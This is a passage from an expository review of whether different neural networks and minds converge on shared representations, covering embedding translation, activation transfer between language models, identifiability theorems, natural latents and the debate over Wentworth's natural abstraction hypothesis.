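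Successful joining shows that the first network's layer contains the information the second needs, in a form that is easy to convert, but not that both networks use the same feature. Suppose every training picture of a 3 has a red band beside it, and the first network recognises the band while the second recognises the digit. The connecting layer can learn to turn "red" into "3", and the joined network will work on such pictures but fail on a 3 with a blue band. Shared training data alone can therefore make two networks compatible, even if they rely on different properties.

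An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's without matched examples, meaning embeddings of the same text from both models. Training adjusts the translation until the results are hard to distinguish from the second model's real embeddings and translating them back recovers the originals. The translated vectors were close to the second model's own embeddings of the same texts, including when the models differed in design, size and training data.

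This can work only if the two sets of vectors have similar shapes. If one model places three texts at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from one another, and another places them at 6, 8 and 10, there is only one way to match the corners of the two triangles. With thousands of texts, such a fit is strong evidence of a common geometry. But Huh and colleagues argue from co-occurrence that models should share a geometry whenever they learn from text with the same statistics. The test also compares only finished embeddings, which the models could have computed by different algorithms.

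### Moving activity between language models

The most demanding test is to put one model's internal activity into another and see whether the second model's output changes accordingly. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) tried this with four small models in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*. Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral are transformers in which each position attends only to earlier ones, while FLAN-T5 has an encoder in which positions can attend in both directions.

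A small network was first trained to convert the source model's activity vector for a question into the target model's. On 20 new questions, a conversion succeeded if the result was closer to the target's own vector for that question than to its vectors for the other 19, so guessing would succeed 5 per cent of the time. Conversion succeeded on 45 to 50 per cent of the questions for the three model pairs without FLAN-T5, but did no better than chance from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5.

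The experimenter then inserted the converted vector into a middle layer of the target as it responded to the prompt "Answer:". The output counted as a success if its representation was closest to that of the source question. In the control condition, the inserted vector came from a different question.

| Source and target | Success with the right vector | Success with the wrong vector |
|---|---|---|
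| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 0% | 3.3% |

Only the first pair showed a statistically significant effect (p = 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs). Even in that pair's successful trials, the output was typically related to the question but didn't answer it. For example, a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle led to text about the number of legs on animals. So even when a vector is easy to convert, the target model may not be able to use it.

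The positive result is fragile. It consists of seven successes in 30 trials, which covered only ten questions with three random seeds each. If the successes came from a few of the questions, the effective sample is smaller than the test assumes.

The experiment cannot isolate architecture as the cause of the differences, although the title attributes them to it. The two failed transfers were between models with the same general design as the successful pair. Mistral also differed from the other target in size and instruction training, and Cárdenas Piepereit does not claim to know which difference mattered. FLAN-T5 differed from the rest in both training objective and attention.

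Some of the similarity that made conversion possible may come from which words appear together in the training text. In two of the models, words on related topics had similar representations at every layer tested, but synonyms did only in Mistral. Conversion could succeed even if the models shared nothing except training text with the same word co-occurrences, because each model would represent questions on the same topic similarly. Successfully inserting a converted vector would show that the target model's later layers could act on it, but not that the two models had computed it in the same way.

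## When does the data alone determine the concepts a learner must have?

If two networks agree because they learned from the same statistics, those statistics might force every successful learner to adopt the same concepts. Theorists test this idea by assuming two learners predict the data equally well and working out what else they must have in common. In these results, the concepts are latent variables, unobserved quantities used to explain the data. The bias of a coin is a latent variable, for example, because we see only the flips. A model is identifiable if the distribution of the observations fixes its latent variables up to a stated class of changes, such as renumbering them. Without further assumptions, models with several latent variables are generally not identifiable.

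### The rotation argument

Suppose a model generates pictures of a disc from two independent latent variables, z₁ for its size and z₂ for its brightness. Each has a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and variance one. The probability density of a pair is proportional to

exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance of the point (z₁, z₂) from the origin. Rotating all the points about the origin therefore leaves their distribution unchanged.

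A second model uses the rotated variables u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. To draw a picture, it rotates them back to z₁ and z₂ and then does what the first model does. A large, bright disc with z = (1, 1) has u = (1.41, 0). Each picture has the same probability under both models, so no amount of data can distinguish them. But the second model has no separate variable for size, since raising u₁ makes the disc both larger and brighter.

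A rotation preserves distances, so similarity scores such as CKA would rate the two sets of latent variables as identical. Other transformations preserve the distribution but change distances. For example, we can turn each point about the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. Each point keeps its distance from the origin and the transformation preserves areas, so the distribution stays the same. Yet two neighbouring points at slightly different distances from the origin can end up on opposite sides of it. So the distribution of the pictures does not even determine which pictures have similar latent variables.

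Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem extends beyond normal distributions. For any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. For two variables spread evenly between 0 and 1, one such transformation converts each to a normal variable by matching percentiles, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and converts back. The values 0.84 and 0.84 become about 1 and 1, then 1.41 and 0, and finally 0.92 and 0.50.

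A method that learns only from the observations cannot tell the old variables from the new ones. If each coordinate of its representation matches one old variable, then each coordinate also mixes all the new ones. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a learner needs an inductive bias to single out one solution, and data from a source that suits this bias.

They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods designed to give each underlying factor its own coordinate. The random seed and a method's settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the experimenters could not pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. All the models had the same convolutional architecture, so the experiments do not show whether another would have given a more useful bias.

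### Auxiliary information

Extra information about each picture can rule out the rotated model. Suppose the pictures come in two batches, and the learner knows which batch each picture belongs to. In the first batch, size and brightness both have a variance of 1. In the second, size has a variance of 4 and brightness still has a variance of 1. Size and brightness are independent within each batch, but the rotated variables have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 in the second. A learner that requires latent variables to be independent within every batch must therefore reject this rotation.

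In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues proved a version of this idea for nonlinear models. The auxiliary variable can be a class label, a time or almost any other additional observation. If there are n latent variables, each with a distribution that has k varying parameters, the learner needs nk + 1 values of the auxiliary variable, and the parameters must vary in sufficiently different ways. For example, with two latent variables whose means and variances both change, the learner would need five values.

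The theorem also requires that, for each value of the auxiliary variable, the latent variables are independent and have distributions from a certain broad family. Apart from noise, different latent values must produce different observations. In most cases, the observations then determine the latent variables except for their order and a separate transformation of each one. For example, a learner might measure size by radius instead of area, but it could not combine size and brightness into one variable.

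The data still cannot rule out the rotation if the latent variables are normally distributed and only their means vary between batches. Shifting the average size in the second batch moves the cloud of points but keeps it round, so the rotated variables stay independent in both batches.

In a test on artificial data with five latent variables and 40 values of the auxiliary variable, the recovered variables had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true ones. Three methods that did not use the auxiliary variable failed to recover the true variables. Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed in the published paper that the theorem holds for discrete observations, but they later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim.

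A learner with the right model may still be unable to work out the latent values behind a particular observation. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, studies this problem in the common factor model, where each observation is a weighted sum of latent factors plus noise. The factor values remain indeterminate even when the number of factors is known and the rotation is settled. Suppose x = z + e, where the latent variable z and the noise e are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance one. An observation of 2 could come from z = 2 with no noise, or from z = 0 with noise of 2. Even if the learner knows the model exactly, its best estimate of z is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.71.

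### Predictions that fix a representation

Many networks do not model where their inputs come from. They only predict a label, such as the next word. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that these predictions can nearly determine the network's last representation. Their theorem covers networks that give label y a probability proportional to

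exp(f(x) · g(y)),

where f(x) is the representation of the input x, g(y) is a vector for the label, and the dot stands for the dot product. Language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 typically have this form, and so do standard image classifiers.

The proof takes three steps. Suppose two networks make exactly the same predictions, and let f′ and g′ be the functions of the second. For any two labels a and b, both networks must give the same ratio of probabilities. Taking logarithms turns this into

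f′(x) · (g′(a) − g′(b)) = f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)).

If each representation has M numbers, M suitable pairs of labels give M such equations. Solving them gives f′(x) = A f(x), where A is the same invertible matrix for every input.

The simplest case has a single number for each input and two labels. If the first network has f(x) = 3 and its labels differ by 2, the logarithm of the odds is 6. If the second network's labels differ by 4, its f′(x) must be 1.5 to give the same odds. The second network's number must also be half the first's for every other input.

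The M pairs of labels must differ in M independent directions, which requires at least M + 1 labels. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a representation of a few thousand numbers has more than enough labels. ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has too few, because its last representation has 2,048 numbers and there are only 1,000 categories. Two such networks could make identical predictions even if their representations differ in directions that don't affect the predictions.

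The proof makes no assumption about how the network computes f(x), so it applies equally to a recurrent network and a transformer whose representations have the same number of dimensions. This is a strong form of independence from architecture, but the two representations can still differ by a linear map, which can stretch some directions more than others and so change distances and nearest neighbours. The theorem also covers only the representation that feeds the output. Earlier layers can differ, even in networks without nonlinearities. Ziyin and Chuang note that most of the lowest-error solutions of a deep linear model do not share representations across layers and networks, but that stochastic gradient descent finds the ones that do.

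Agreement between two learned representations does not show that either matches the true source of the data. For example, the rotated and unrotated models of the disc are linear maps of each other, but only one has a variable for size. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) sets out to establish that a learned representation does match the source.

### When predictions are only nearly equal

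Real networks never make exactly the same predictions, and networks whose predictions differ only slightly can have very different representations. Suppose two networks each represent an input by a single number, the log odds that the answer is yes.

| Input | First network's number | Second network's number | First network's probability of yes | Second network's probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
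| A | 10 | 20 | 99.995% | 99.9999998% |
| B | 20 | 10 | 99.9999998% | 99.995% |
| C | −10 | −10 | 0.005% | 0.005% |

The two networks' probabilities never differ by more than 0.005 percentage points, yet A is closer to C than B is in the first network, but farther in the second. No linear map turns the first set of numbers into the second, since it would have to double A and halve B. This mismatch is possible because the prediction formula contains an exponential, so once a network is nearly certain, large changes in its representation barely change its probabilities.

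Two networks' representations can also differ in directions that barely affect the probability of any label. If the label vectors differ by at most 0.001 in some direction, moving a representation by 10 in that direction changes the logarithm of the odds between any two labels by at most 0.01. To guarantee similar representations, a theorem therefore needs a stricter measure of agreement than the average difference in probability, or extra restrictions on the networks.

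Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, restricts the models. A transducer is a system with hidden states that receives actions and produces outputs. In one example, the output alternates between 0 and 1 while the action is "continue", and the action "stay" freezes the system for a step. Two hidden states are enough to produce this behavior. A four-state transducer can behave the same way, and merging its states in pairs gives the two-state version.

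Not every behaviour has one smallest transducer to which all the others reduce. Two restricted classes do have a unique smallest version. These are linear transducers, whose states are vectors and whose calculations may involve negative "probabilities", and predictive transducers, in which the last state, action and output determine the next state. Cifuentes proves that this uniqueness holds approximately when behaviours differ slightly. All the smallest linear transducers for behaviours close enough to a given one map approximately onto the same transducer, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. A similar result holds for predictive transducers under some mild conditions. For unrestricted transducers, he shows that even approximate uniqueness fails.

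The constant of proportionality depends on the behaviour, so two models with similar predictions could still differ greatly in structure. The linear result also applies only to the smallest models, and a trained network need not contain the smallest model of its data.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for the latent variables that any other learner must be able to express, rather than trying to determine every latent variable. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. They agree on the probability of every combination of X₁ and X₂, but their latent variables may differ.

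Each agent's latent variable must satisfy mediation, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known. The latent variable explains everything the observations have in common. Redundancy is a separate condition, under which X₁ and X₂ each determine the variable on their own. A latent variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

Suppose X₁ consists of a bit S and a random bit N₁, and X₂ consists of the same bit S and another random bit N₂. Either observation alone determines S, so S is redundant. Given S, only the independent bits N₁ and N₂ remain unknown, so S is also a mediator and therefore an exact natural latent.

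The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let M be a mediator and R a redundant variable, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given any value of M, the observations X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too.

Now let p be the probability that R has some value r, given m. Because f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent given m, the probability that both equal r is p². But they are always equal, so this probability is also p. Since p = p², p must be 0 or 1. Given m, each value of R is therefore either certain or impossible, so R is a function of M.

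Bob's latent variable is a mediator. If Alice's is natural, it is redundant, so by the theorem it is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator he uses. If Bob's is also natural, each is a function of the other, and the two differ only in the labels of their values.

Conversely, only a natural latent can give Alice a guarantee that covers every latent variable Bob might choose. Bob could use X₁ itself, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He could equally use X₂. Alice's latent variable must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

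The guarantee covers what information a learner's latent variable contains, but not which features represent it. Suppose X₁ stores N₁ and a bit that is one when S and N₁ differ. If Bob uses X₁ as his latent variable, he can work out S, even though neither of his two bits equals S. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to represent natural latents explicitly, because a natural latent contains the least information of any mediator, but they offer this as an intuition and do not prove it.

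### What happens when the observations are noisy

A little noise can rule out an exact natural latent. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are copies of a fair bit B, and noise flips each copy independently with probability 0.1. All four combinations of X₁ and X₂ can occur. A redundant variable would have to satisfy f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for all four, so it would have to be constant. But a constant is a mediator only if X₁ and X₂ are independent, and they agree 82 per cent of the time instead of 50, so no exact natural latent exists.

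The table compares three approximate candidates. The middle column gives the mutual information left between the copies once the candidate is known, which is zero for a perfect mediator. The last column gives the uncertainty (entropy) left about the candidate once one copy is known, which is zero for a perfectly redundant variable.

| Candidate | Information still shared by the copies | Uncertainty given one copy |
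|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.32 bits | 0 |
| The original bit B | 0 | 0.47 bits given either copy |
| The first copy | 0 | 0 given the first copy, 0.68 bits given the second |

Wentworth and Lorell prove that the theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. The uncertainty about Alice's latent variable, given Bob's, is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. For B this bound is 2 × 0.47 = 0.94 bits, which is almost useless because the variable has only one bit of uncertainty to begin with.

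Larger observations can give a much better guarantee. If X₁ and X₂ each contain 11 noisy copies of B, a majority vote is nearly always right, and the uncertainty about B given either observation falls to about 0.0015 bits. Bob's latent variable must then determine B to within 0.003 bits. Similarly, in a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, any chunk containing many molecules gives a precise estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, the detailed states of chunks that are not too close together are approximately independent. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

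Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two medians disagree in about 2 per cent of cases, mostly when the bias is close to one half. Given the second batch of flips, the uncertainty about the first median is 0.058 bits.

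The flips are independent given the coin's bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. The theorem therefore implies that the bias determines the first median to within 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. Because the first batch determines its own median exactly, a more careful count lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The median is not a natural latent, because knowing that both batches had mostly heads does not make them independent. A batch with 900 heads still suggests a much stronger bias than one with 510.

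The approximate theorem also requires specifying a joint distribution over Alice's and Bob's latent variables, although neither agent's model includes the other's. If Alice's natural latent is exact, it is a function of the observations, so its relation to Bob's latent variable follows automatically. But an approximate natural latent may contain randomness of its own, so how well Bob's latent variable determines it depends on the joint distribution.

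### A withdrawn proof and its replacement

Earlier work on natural latents used a weaker condition than redundancy, requiring only that X₂ give no further information about the latent variable once X₁ is known, and vice versa. A mediator that satisfies this condition is a stochastic natural latent. For example, Alice's latent variable could be the shared bit S paired with a private coin flip. Neither observation gives any information about the flip, so the pair meets the weaker condition. But Bob's latent variable cannot determine her flip, so the guarantee fails.

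Dropping the coin flip easily fixes the problem here. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a similar fix always works, so that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, one that satisfies redundancy also exists, with errors of comparable size. The conjecture matters in practice because stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data. Here *approximately* has the meaning given in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, where a variable is approximately determined by another if little of its entropy remains once the other is known.

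In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof in which the errors grew by a factor of about nine. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen then found counterexamples to a theorem the proof relied on, which invalidated it. The theorems in *Natural Latents*, published the following month, do not use the faulty step.

Harwood and Gillen kept looking for a fix. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* gives an intermediate result: if a latent variable is a function of X₁ and X₂ together, then once one observation is known, the remaining uncertainty about the latent variable is at most the remaining uncertainty about the other observation. For the two noisy copies, this limit is 0.68 bits.

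A new proof followed on 11 August 2026, written with the help of language models and checked by the proof software Lean. It shows that the total error grows by at most a factor of 1,771. This settles the question in principle, but the guarantee is weak. Guaranteeing a total error of at most 0.1 bits requires a stochastic natural latent with a total error below 0.00006 bits. Contributors have since reported machine-checked proofs that lower the factor to 96, and examples in which it must be at least 1.95. Numerical searches suggest that the true value is close to two.

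The theorem has to add the mediation and redundancy errors together, because a version that forbids any increase in the mediation error is false. For a counterexample, take the noisy copies and let a latent variable equal the first copy with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise be blank. Its mediation error is 0.317 bits and its redundancy error is 0.007 bits. A constant has a mediation error of 0.320 bits, which is slightly larger, so this version of the theorem rules it out. Every other function of the two copies has a total redundancy error of at least 0.68 bits, about 100 times that of the latent variable.

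### Objections to the theory

In 2023, critics objected that a central result of the research programme held only for infinitely many variables. The information shared by infinitely many variables was not always the limit of the information shared by larger and larger finite sets of them. The result therefore did not clearly apply to an everyday category such as windows, of which there are only finitely many. The 2025 theorems meet this objection because they apply to as few as two observations and quantify the error.

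Another objection was that the theory came close to assuming its conclusion. An important theorem assumed that a small summary of the observations captures everything relevant about the latent variable, but the theory needs to explain why such summaries exist. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap.

The 2025 work partly fills this gap by showing that an exact natural latent exists if and only if some quantity can be computed from either observation alone and the observations are independent given that quantity. This condition can be used to recognise a natural latent in a known distribution, but it does not show how often real observations meet it, even approximately. The natural abstraction hypothesis depends on how often they do, because it claims that a wide variety of minds will share concepts.

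Critics also suspected that a definition loose enough to cover windows would admit a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would decide which of them it uses. The shared-bit example gives some support to this worry. One observation contains the bits S and N₁, and the other contains S and N₂. If we instead put both copies of S in the first observation and N₁ and N₂ in the second, the distribution of the four bits stays the same, but the observations become independent. A constant is then a natural latent, and S is not, because the second observation contains no information about it.

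### What each theorem assumes about the learner

All the positive results require learners to have more in common than the data.

| Result | Agreement in predictions | What the learners must share | Restriction on the models | What they must then have in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khemakhem and colleagues | exact | an auxiliary variable | latent variables independent for each value of the auxiliary variable; noise aside, different latent values give different observations | latent variables, usually up to order and separate transformations |
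| Roeder and colleagues | exact | inputs and labels | predictions from dot products; equally many dimensions; enough labels | the last representation, up to a linear map |
| Cifuentes | approximate | actions and outputs | smallest linear or predictive transducers | approximately the same smallest transducer |
| Wentworth and Lorell | exact on two or more observations | a division into observations | latent variables that make the observations independent, at least approximately | the information in a natural latent, if one exists |

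Convolution, attention and recurrence do not appear in any of the theorems, but the assumptions can still involve architecture. The dot product in the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, for example, is part of a network's design. Architecture can also influence how a learner divides data into observations. A vision transformer receives a photograph as square patches, while a perceptron receives an ungrouped list of pixels.

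Theorems that require two networks to make exactly the same predictions can exclude some pairs of architectures altogether. For example, a permutation-invariant network cannot detect whether two 1s in its input are adjacent, so it can never match the predictions of a convolutional network that has learned to do so. The theorems then do not apply to the pair, even if both networks train on the same unlimited supply of data.

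## Does convergence come from the world or from the likeness of the learners?

The theorems about latent variables guarantee shared concepts only for learners that already have something in common, such as a way of dividing the world into observations. When real learners agree, the reason could therefore be the structure of the world or the similarity of the learners. According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, the agreement comes mostly from the structure of the world.

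The hypothesis makes three claims. The first is that the world abstracts well, meaning that the information about a thing that matters far away from it usually fits into a summary much smaller than a full description. For example, a full water bottle contains more than 10²⁴ molecules, but six numbers describe its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. The second claim is that people's everyday concepts are mostly these summaries, and the third is that a wide variety of other minds will learn roughly the same ones.

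### Wentworth's reasons

Wentworth's main reason is physical, as he explains in the 2022 AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. Distant things influence each other only through whatever lies between them, and noise along the way destroys most of the detail. If a message loses a tenth of its content each time one person repeats it to the next, only about 0.5 per cent remains after 50 repetitions. According to Wentworth's telephone theorem, in any world where things directly affect only their neighbours, the only information that survives over a long enough distance is what each step passes on almost perfectly.

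Chaos has a similar effect. When billiard balls collide without losing energy, each collision roughly doubles any error in an observer's estimate of a ball's path. An error of one nanometre that doubled each time would exceed the width of a ball after 26 collisions. The balls' total energy stays the same, so it remains useful for prediction long after the original positions stop helping.

Wentworth also argues that science could not work as it does unless small summaries were often sufficient. Children learn what "apple" means from one or two examples, which would be impossible without a bias. Wentworth infers that children already expect words to refer to certain kinds of things, and natural abstractions would explain which kinds.

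However, the evidence from children does not favour the world over the learner as the source of convergence, because human brains are alike. A shared inborn bias would let a child guess what an adult means by "apple", even if the concept suited no other kind of mind. The telephone theorem describes which information survives in the world, but Wentworth said in the interview that his mathematics did not yet address which minds would use it.

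### The case for the learners

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share abstractions almost entirely because the minds themselves are similar. They need similar senses, since a system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue". They need similar environments, since somebody on an island without computers has no concept of a laptop. They need similar constraints, since a system with enough memory can treat every case separately, and a tarantula's brain is too small for the concept "Bulgaria". They also need similar goals. Honeybees recognise the dance that signals nectar nearby, but most people have no use for this concept. If the hypothesis required similarity in all these respects, it would be close to trivial, because identical minds will form the same concepts.

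The essay isolates the effect of goals with an imaginary game on a 6-by-6 board of black and white pixels. A player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one pixel at a time and can flip the pixel under it. The board starts in a random state, and the player receives a score after a million steps. Player A gets a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Player B gets a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square.

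| Region | Pixels | Colour A wants | Colour B wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half of the rim | 10 | black | white |
| Top half of the inner square | 8 | black | black |
| Bottom half of the inner square | 8 | white | black |
| Bottom half of the rim | 10 | white | white |

With plenty of memory, either player could store a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels. If programs have to be short, A will do better with one rule for "top half" and another for "bottom half", while B will need "outer rim" and "inner square". Knowing which half a pixel is in gives no information about whether it is in the inner square, because the inner square takes up four ninths of each half. A board that earns A all 36 points earns B only 18, which is also the average for a random board.

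The game shows how goals alone could produce different concepts, but its board has no structure for a natural abstraction to summarise. The pixels start out independent, so no part of the board carries information about any other part, and the only natural latent is a constant. The game therefore doesn't show what would happen if the world's structure favoured one concept and the player's goal favoured another.

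A comment on the essay changes the game by putting both players on the same board. A then has to predict which pixels B will flip, so A has a reason to learn "outer rim" too.

### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth agrees that minds need roughly the same environment, but he does not accept the other three conditions. He expects differences in senses to matter less as minds become more capable. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. He also expects minds with different goals and constraints to converge if their goals reward general-purpose abilities and the minds acquire those abilities.

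With some goals, an agent finds out only late what it has to do, so it benefits from general abilities. If players learn a game's scoring rule only halfway through, they should spend the first half gathering information and building tools that would be useful under many rules. For the same reason, concepts that help with many possible goals are worth learning early.

On Wentworth's view, each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. Narrow or weak agents use a subset of them, and agents with similar senses or goals use similar subsets. An agent has to use natural abstractions to reason both correctly and efficiently. Simulating every particle instead might take exponentially more computation, and using a summary that does not fit the world would lead to wrong predictions.

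### Could anything refute the reply?

Wentworth accepts that it would count against the hypothesis if capable agents with different goals or constraints did not converge. But he also holds that a fully general agent must be able to use nearly all the natural abstractions. By that definition, general agents share these abstractions automatically, and any agent that lacks one counts as narrow. To test the hypothesis fairly, researchers would have to measure generality in some other way, such as by how many unfamiliar tasks an agent can learn. They would also have to work out an environment's natural abstractions before looking inside any agent.

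The claim that the set is discrete is easier to test, because it applies to narrow agents too. Suppose the board is a continuous square, and everything above a certain line changes colour together. Each player sees only a small part of the board and has to predict the rest, so the line is useful to all of them. The experimenters give each player a scoring boundary at a different height. If all the players learned to represent the line, this would support Wentworth. If each represented only its own scoring boundary, their concepts would form a continuum, which he does not expect.

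*Abstractions are not Natural* also mentions a more gradual version of the hypothesis, in which a small change in an agent's goals changes its concepts only slightly. This version still makes a substantive claim while allowing agents' concepts to differ somewhat. But testing it would require measuring how similar two agents' goals are and how similar their concepts are.

### Does pressure depend on the observer?

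The pressure, volume and temperature of a gas are standard examples of natural abstractions, because they summarise nearly everything we can predict about its state much later from measuring it now. Martín Soto objected that pressure is useful to us because we care about large-scale patterns. An agent that cared only about the position of one particle would have no use for it, since the particle is equally likely to be anywhere in the container, whatever the pressure.

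Wentworth replied that no other measurement would help such an agent either, because its instruments have limited precision and chaos soon makes the particle's position unpredictable. Soto pointed out that the right summary then depends on what an observer can measure, and Wentworth agreed. He again argued that capable agents can extend their senses and so learn concepts that their original senses did not suggest.

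The billiard balls show how weak this dependence on the observer can be. If errors double with every collision, an instrument a thousand times more precise extends predictions by only about ten collisions. Observers with very different instruments would therefore agree on which quantities are worth tracking over long periods. In a system without chaos, a better instrument could make a more lasting difference.

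A macrostate is a large-scale state of a system, such as a gas at a particular pressure and temperature, that many arrangements of its particles could produce. Shalizi and Moore argue in *What Is a Macrostate?* that macrostates are both subjective and objective. They start with the quantities an observer can measure, which depend on the observer. They then refine the states until the current state predicts the future as well as the whole history would, and this refinement depends on the system's dynamics.

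Suppose a traffic light repeats the cycle red, amber, green, amber. An observer who sees its colours needs four states, because amber leads to green after red and to red after green. An observer who can only tell whether the amber lamp is on needs two, because on and off alternate. Each description is correct for its observer, and the two are consistent because the two-state description merges states of the four-state one.

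### Convergence without natural abstractions

The 2026 essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a middle position by comparing learning to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies, although their ancestors were very different, because both need to swim fast without wasting energy. But the shared shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid hunt in the same water but have no backbone, and they look quite different. Similarly, learners may reach the same abstraction because they face similar pressures in similar environments, and they may stop doing so if the architecture, training or optimisation pressure changes.

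Some pressures affect every physical mind. Computation always uses resources, and treating an apple as a single object can reduce about 10²⁵ quantities to a few. The essay therefore predicts that aliens would have arithmetic, geometry and some notion of objects. If they lived at a similar scale to us, they would probably also have concepts such as "liquid" and "container". They would share "money" and "promise" only if they studied Earth or learned from human data.

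The essay's main example of agreement that depends on architecture, the multi-resolution image classifier, is weak because the classifier fails under stronger attacks. Natural and convergent abstractions can also be hard to distinguish. Wings evolved several times because physics limits how an animal can fly, so their repeated evolution is evidence about both the world and the pressures on animals. In practice, the two kinds of abstraction differ in how much variation among learners they should survive.

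A separate argument from 2026 is that the training data reflect a human point of view. Photographs show what people chose to photograph, at wavelengths people can see, and most text describes the world in human categories. Networks trained on both may therefore converge on the human-scale world as people measure it, without finding concepts that every mind would share. Combining all available datasets would not solve the problem, because human instruments and theories shaped them all. Networks trained only on quantum simulations or the distribution of galaxies might form very different concepts.

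The evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis comes largely from human photographs and text, so it is fair to object to treating it as evidence about all minds. But the objection does not show that networks trained on other data would disagree with these networks about things both encounter. Wentworth's hypothesis already assumes a shared environment, so a network trained only on data about galaxies would not refute it by lacking a concept of a chair.

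### The ugly duckling theorem

What counts as similar depends on which properties we compare, so it isn't enough to explain a concept by saying that it groups similar things together. Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem (1969) shows this in an extreme form. Given a whale, a shark, a bat and a pigeon, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible classes, because a class can include or exclude each animal.

A class that contains both the whale and the shark can also contain the bat, the pigeon, both, or neither, so there are four such classes. Any other pair, such as the whale and the pigeon, also shares exactly four classes. If every class counts as one property, all pairs are equally similar. By the same reasoning, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

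To make some pairs more similar than others, we must give some classes more weight. If "lives in the sea" counts three times, the whale and the shark score six and every other pair scores four. If "mammal" counts three times instead, the whale's closest match is the bat. The theorem has the same weakness as the no-free-lunch theorem, which gives equal weight to every possible function. It shows only that similarity requires a weighting, not that all weightings are equally good.

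In the AXRP interview, Wentworth places whales at the edge of both the fish cluster and the mammal cluster. He adds that biologists prefer to group whales with mammals because this is useful for a wider range of purposes, such as studying metabolism and genes. That reason is sensible, but it makes the weights depend on purposes.

One defence of natural abstractions is that information theory avoids this choice, because mutual information does not depend on distances. In the comments on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a defender gives the example of dots drawn from two bell-shaped sources on a plane and then warped until they no longer form visible clusters. The two sources are still part of the shortest description of the dots, so a learner can recover them.

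This defence only partly succeeds. A warp can also turn a distribution with two peaks into a single bell curve, so the number of sources we infer from one set of dots depends on which warps count as simple. The answer is more secure if the dots come in pairs from the same source, because each dot then carries information about its partner, and relabelling individual dots one for one cannot change the amount. But we first have to know which dots form pairs, and we need a probability distribution over the dots to calculate the information, so the weighting still enters through that distribution and through how we divide the data into observations.

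Wentworth's answer is that the division comes from physics, because things directly affect only their neighbours in space and time. This is a good reason to reject variables that mix distant places, but it does not determine where one chunk of the world ends and the next begins. Wentworth writes that "we can pick the chunks" so that their summaries are small. This choice does no harm if many different learners would pick the same chunks, but that is part of the hypothesis and still has to be shown.

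### What each side predicts

Comparing an ordinary person with an ordinary neural network cannot settle the dispute, because they differ in too many ways. The table shows what each position implies when only one factor changes. Some entries are extrapolations, since *Abstractions are not Natural* does not discuss network architecture or optimisation pressure separately.

| Factor changed | Natural abstractions | Likeness of the learners | Convergent abstractions |
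|---|---|---|---|
| Senses | differences shrink as capability grows | concepts differ | basic concepts agree, others depend on the senses |
| Environment | concepts may differ | concepts may differ | concepts may differ |
| Memory and computation | weaker agents use fewer of the same concepts | concepts differ, or one agent needs none | agreement while both must save computation |
| Goals | general agents agree, narrow agents use subsets | concepts differ | agreement may fail |
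| Architecture | capable networks agree | concepts differ if the architecture changes what is easy to compute | agreement may fail |
| Optimisation pressure | agreement holds | agreement fails if the pressures on the learners differ | agreement may fail |

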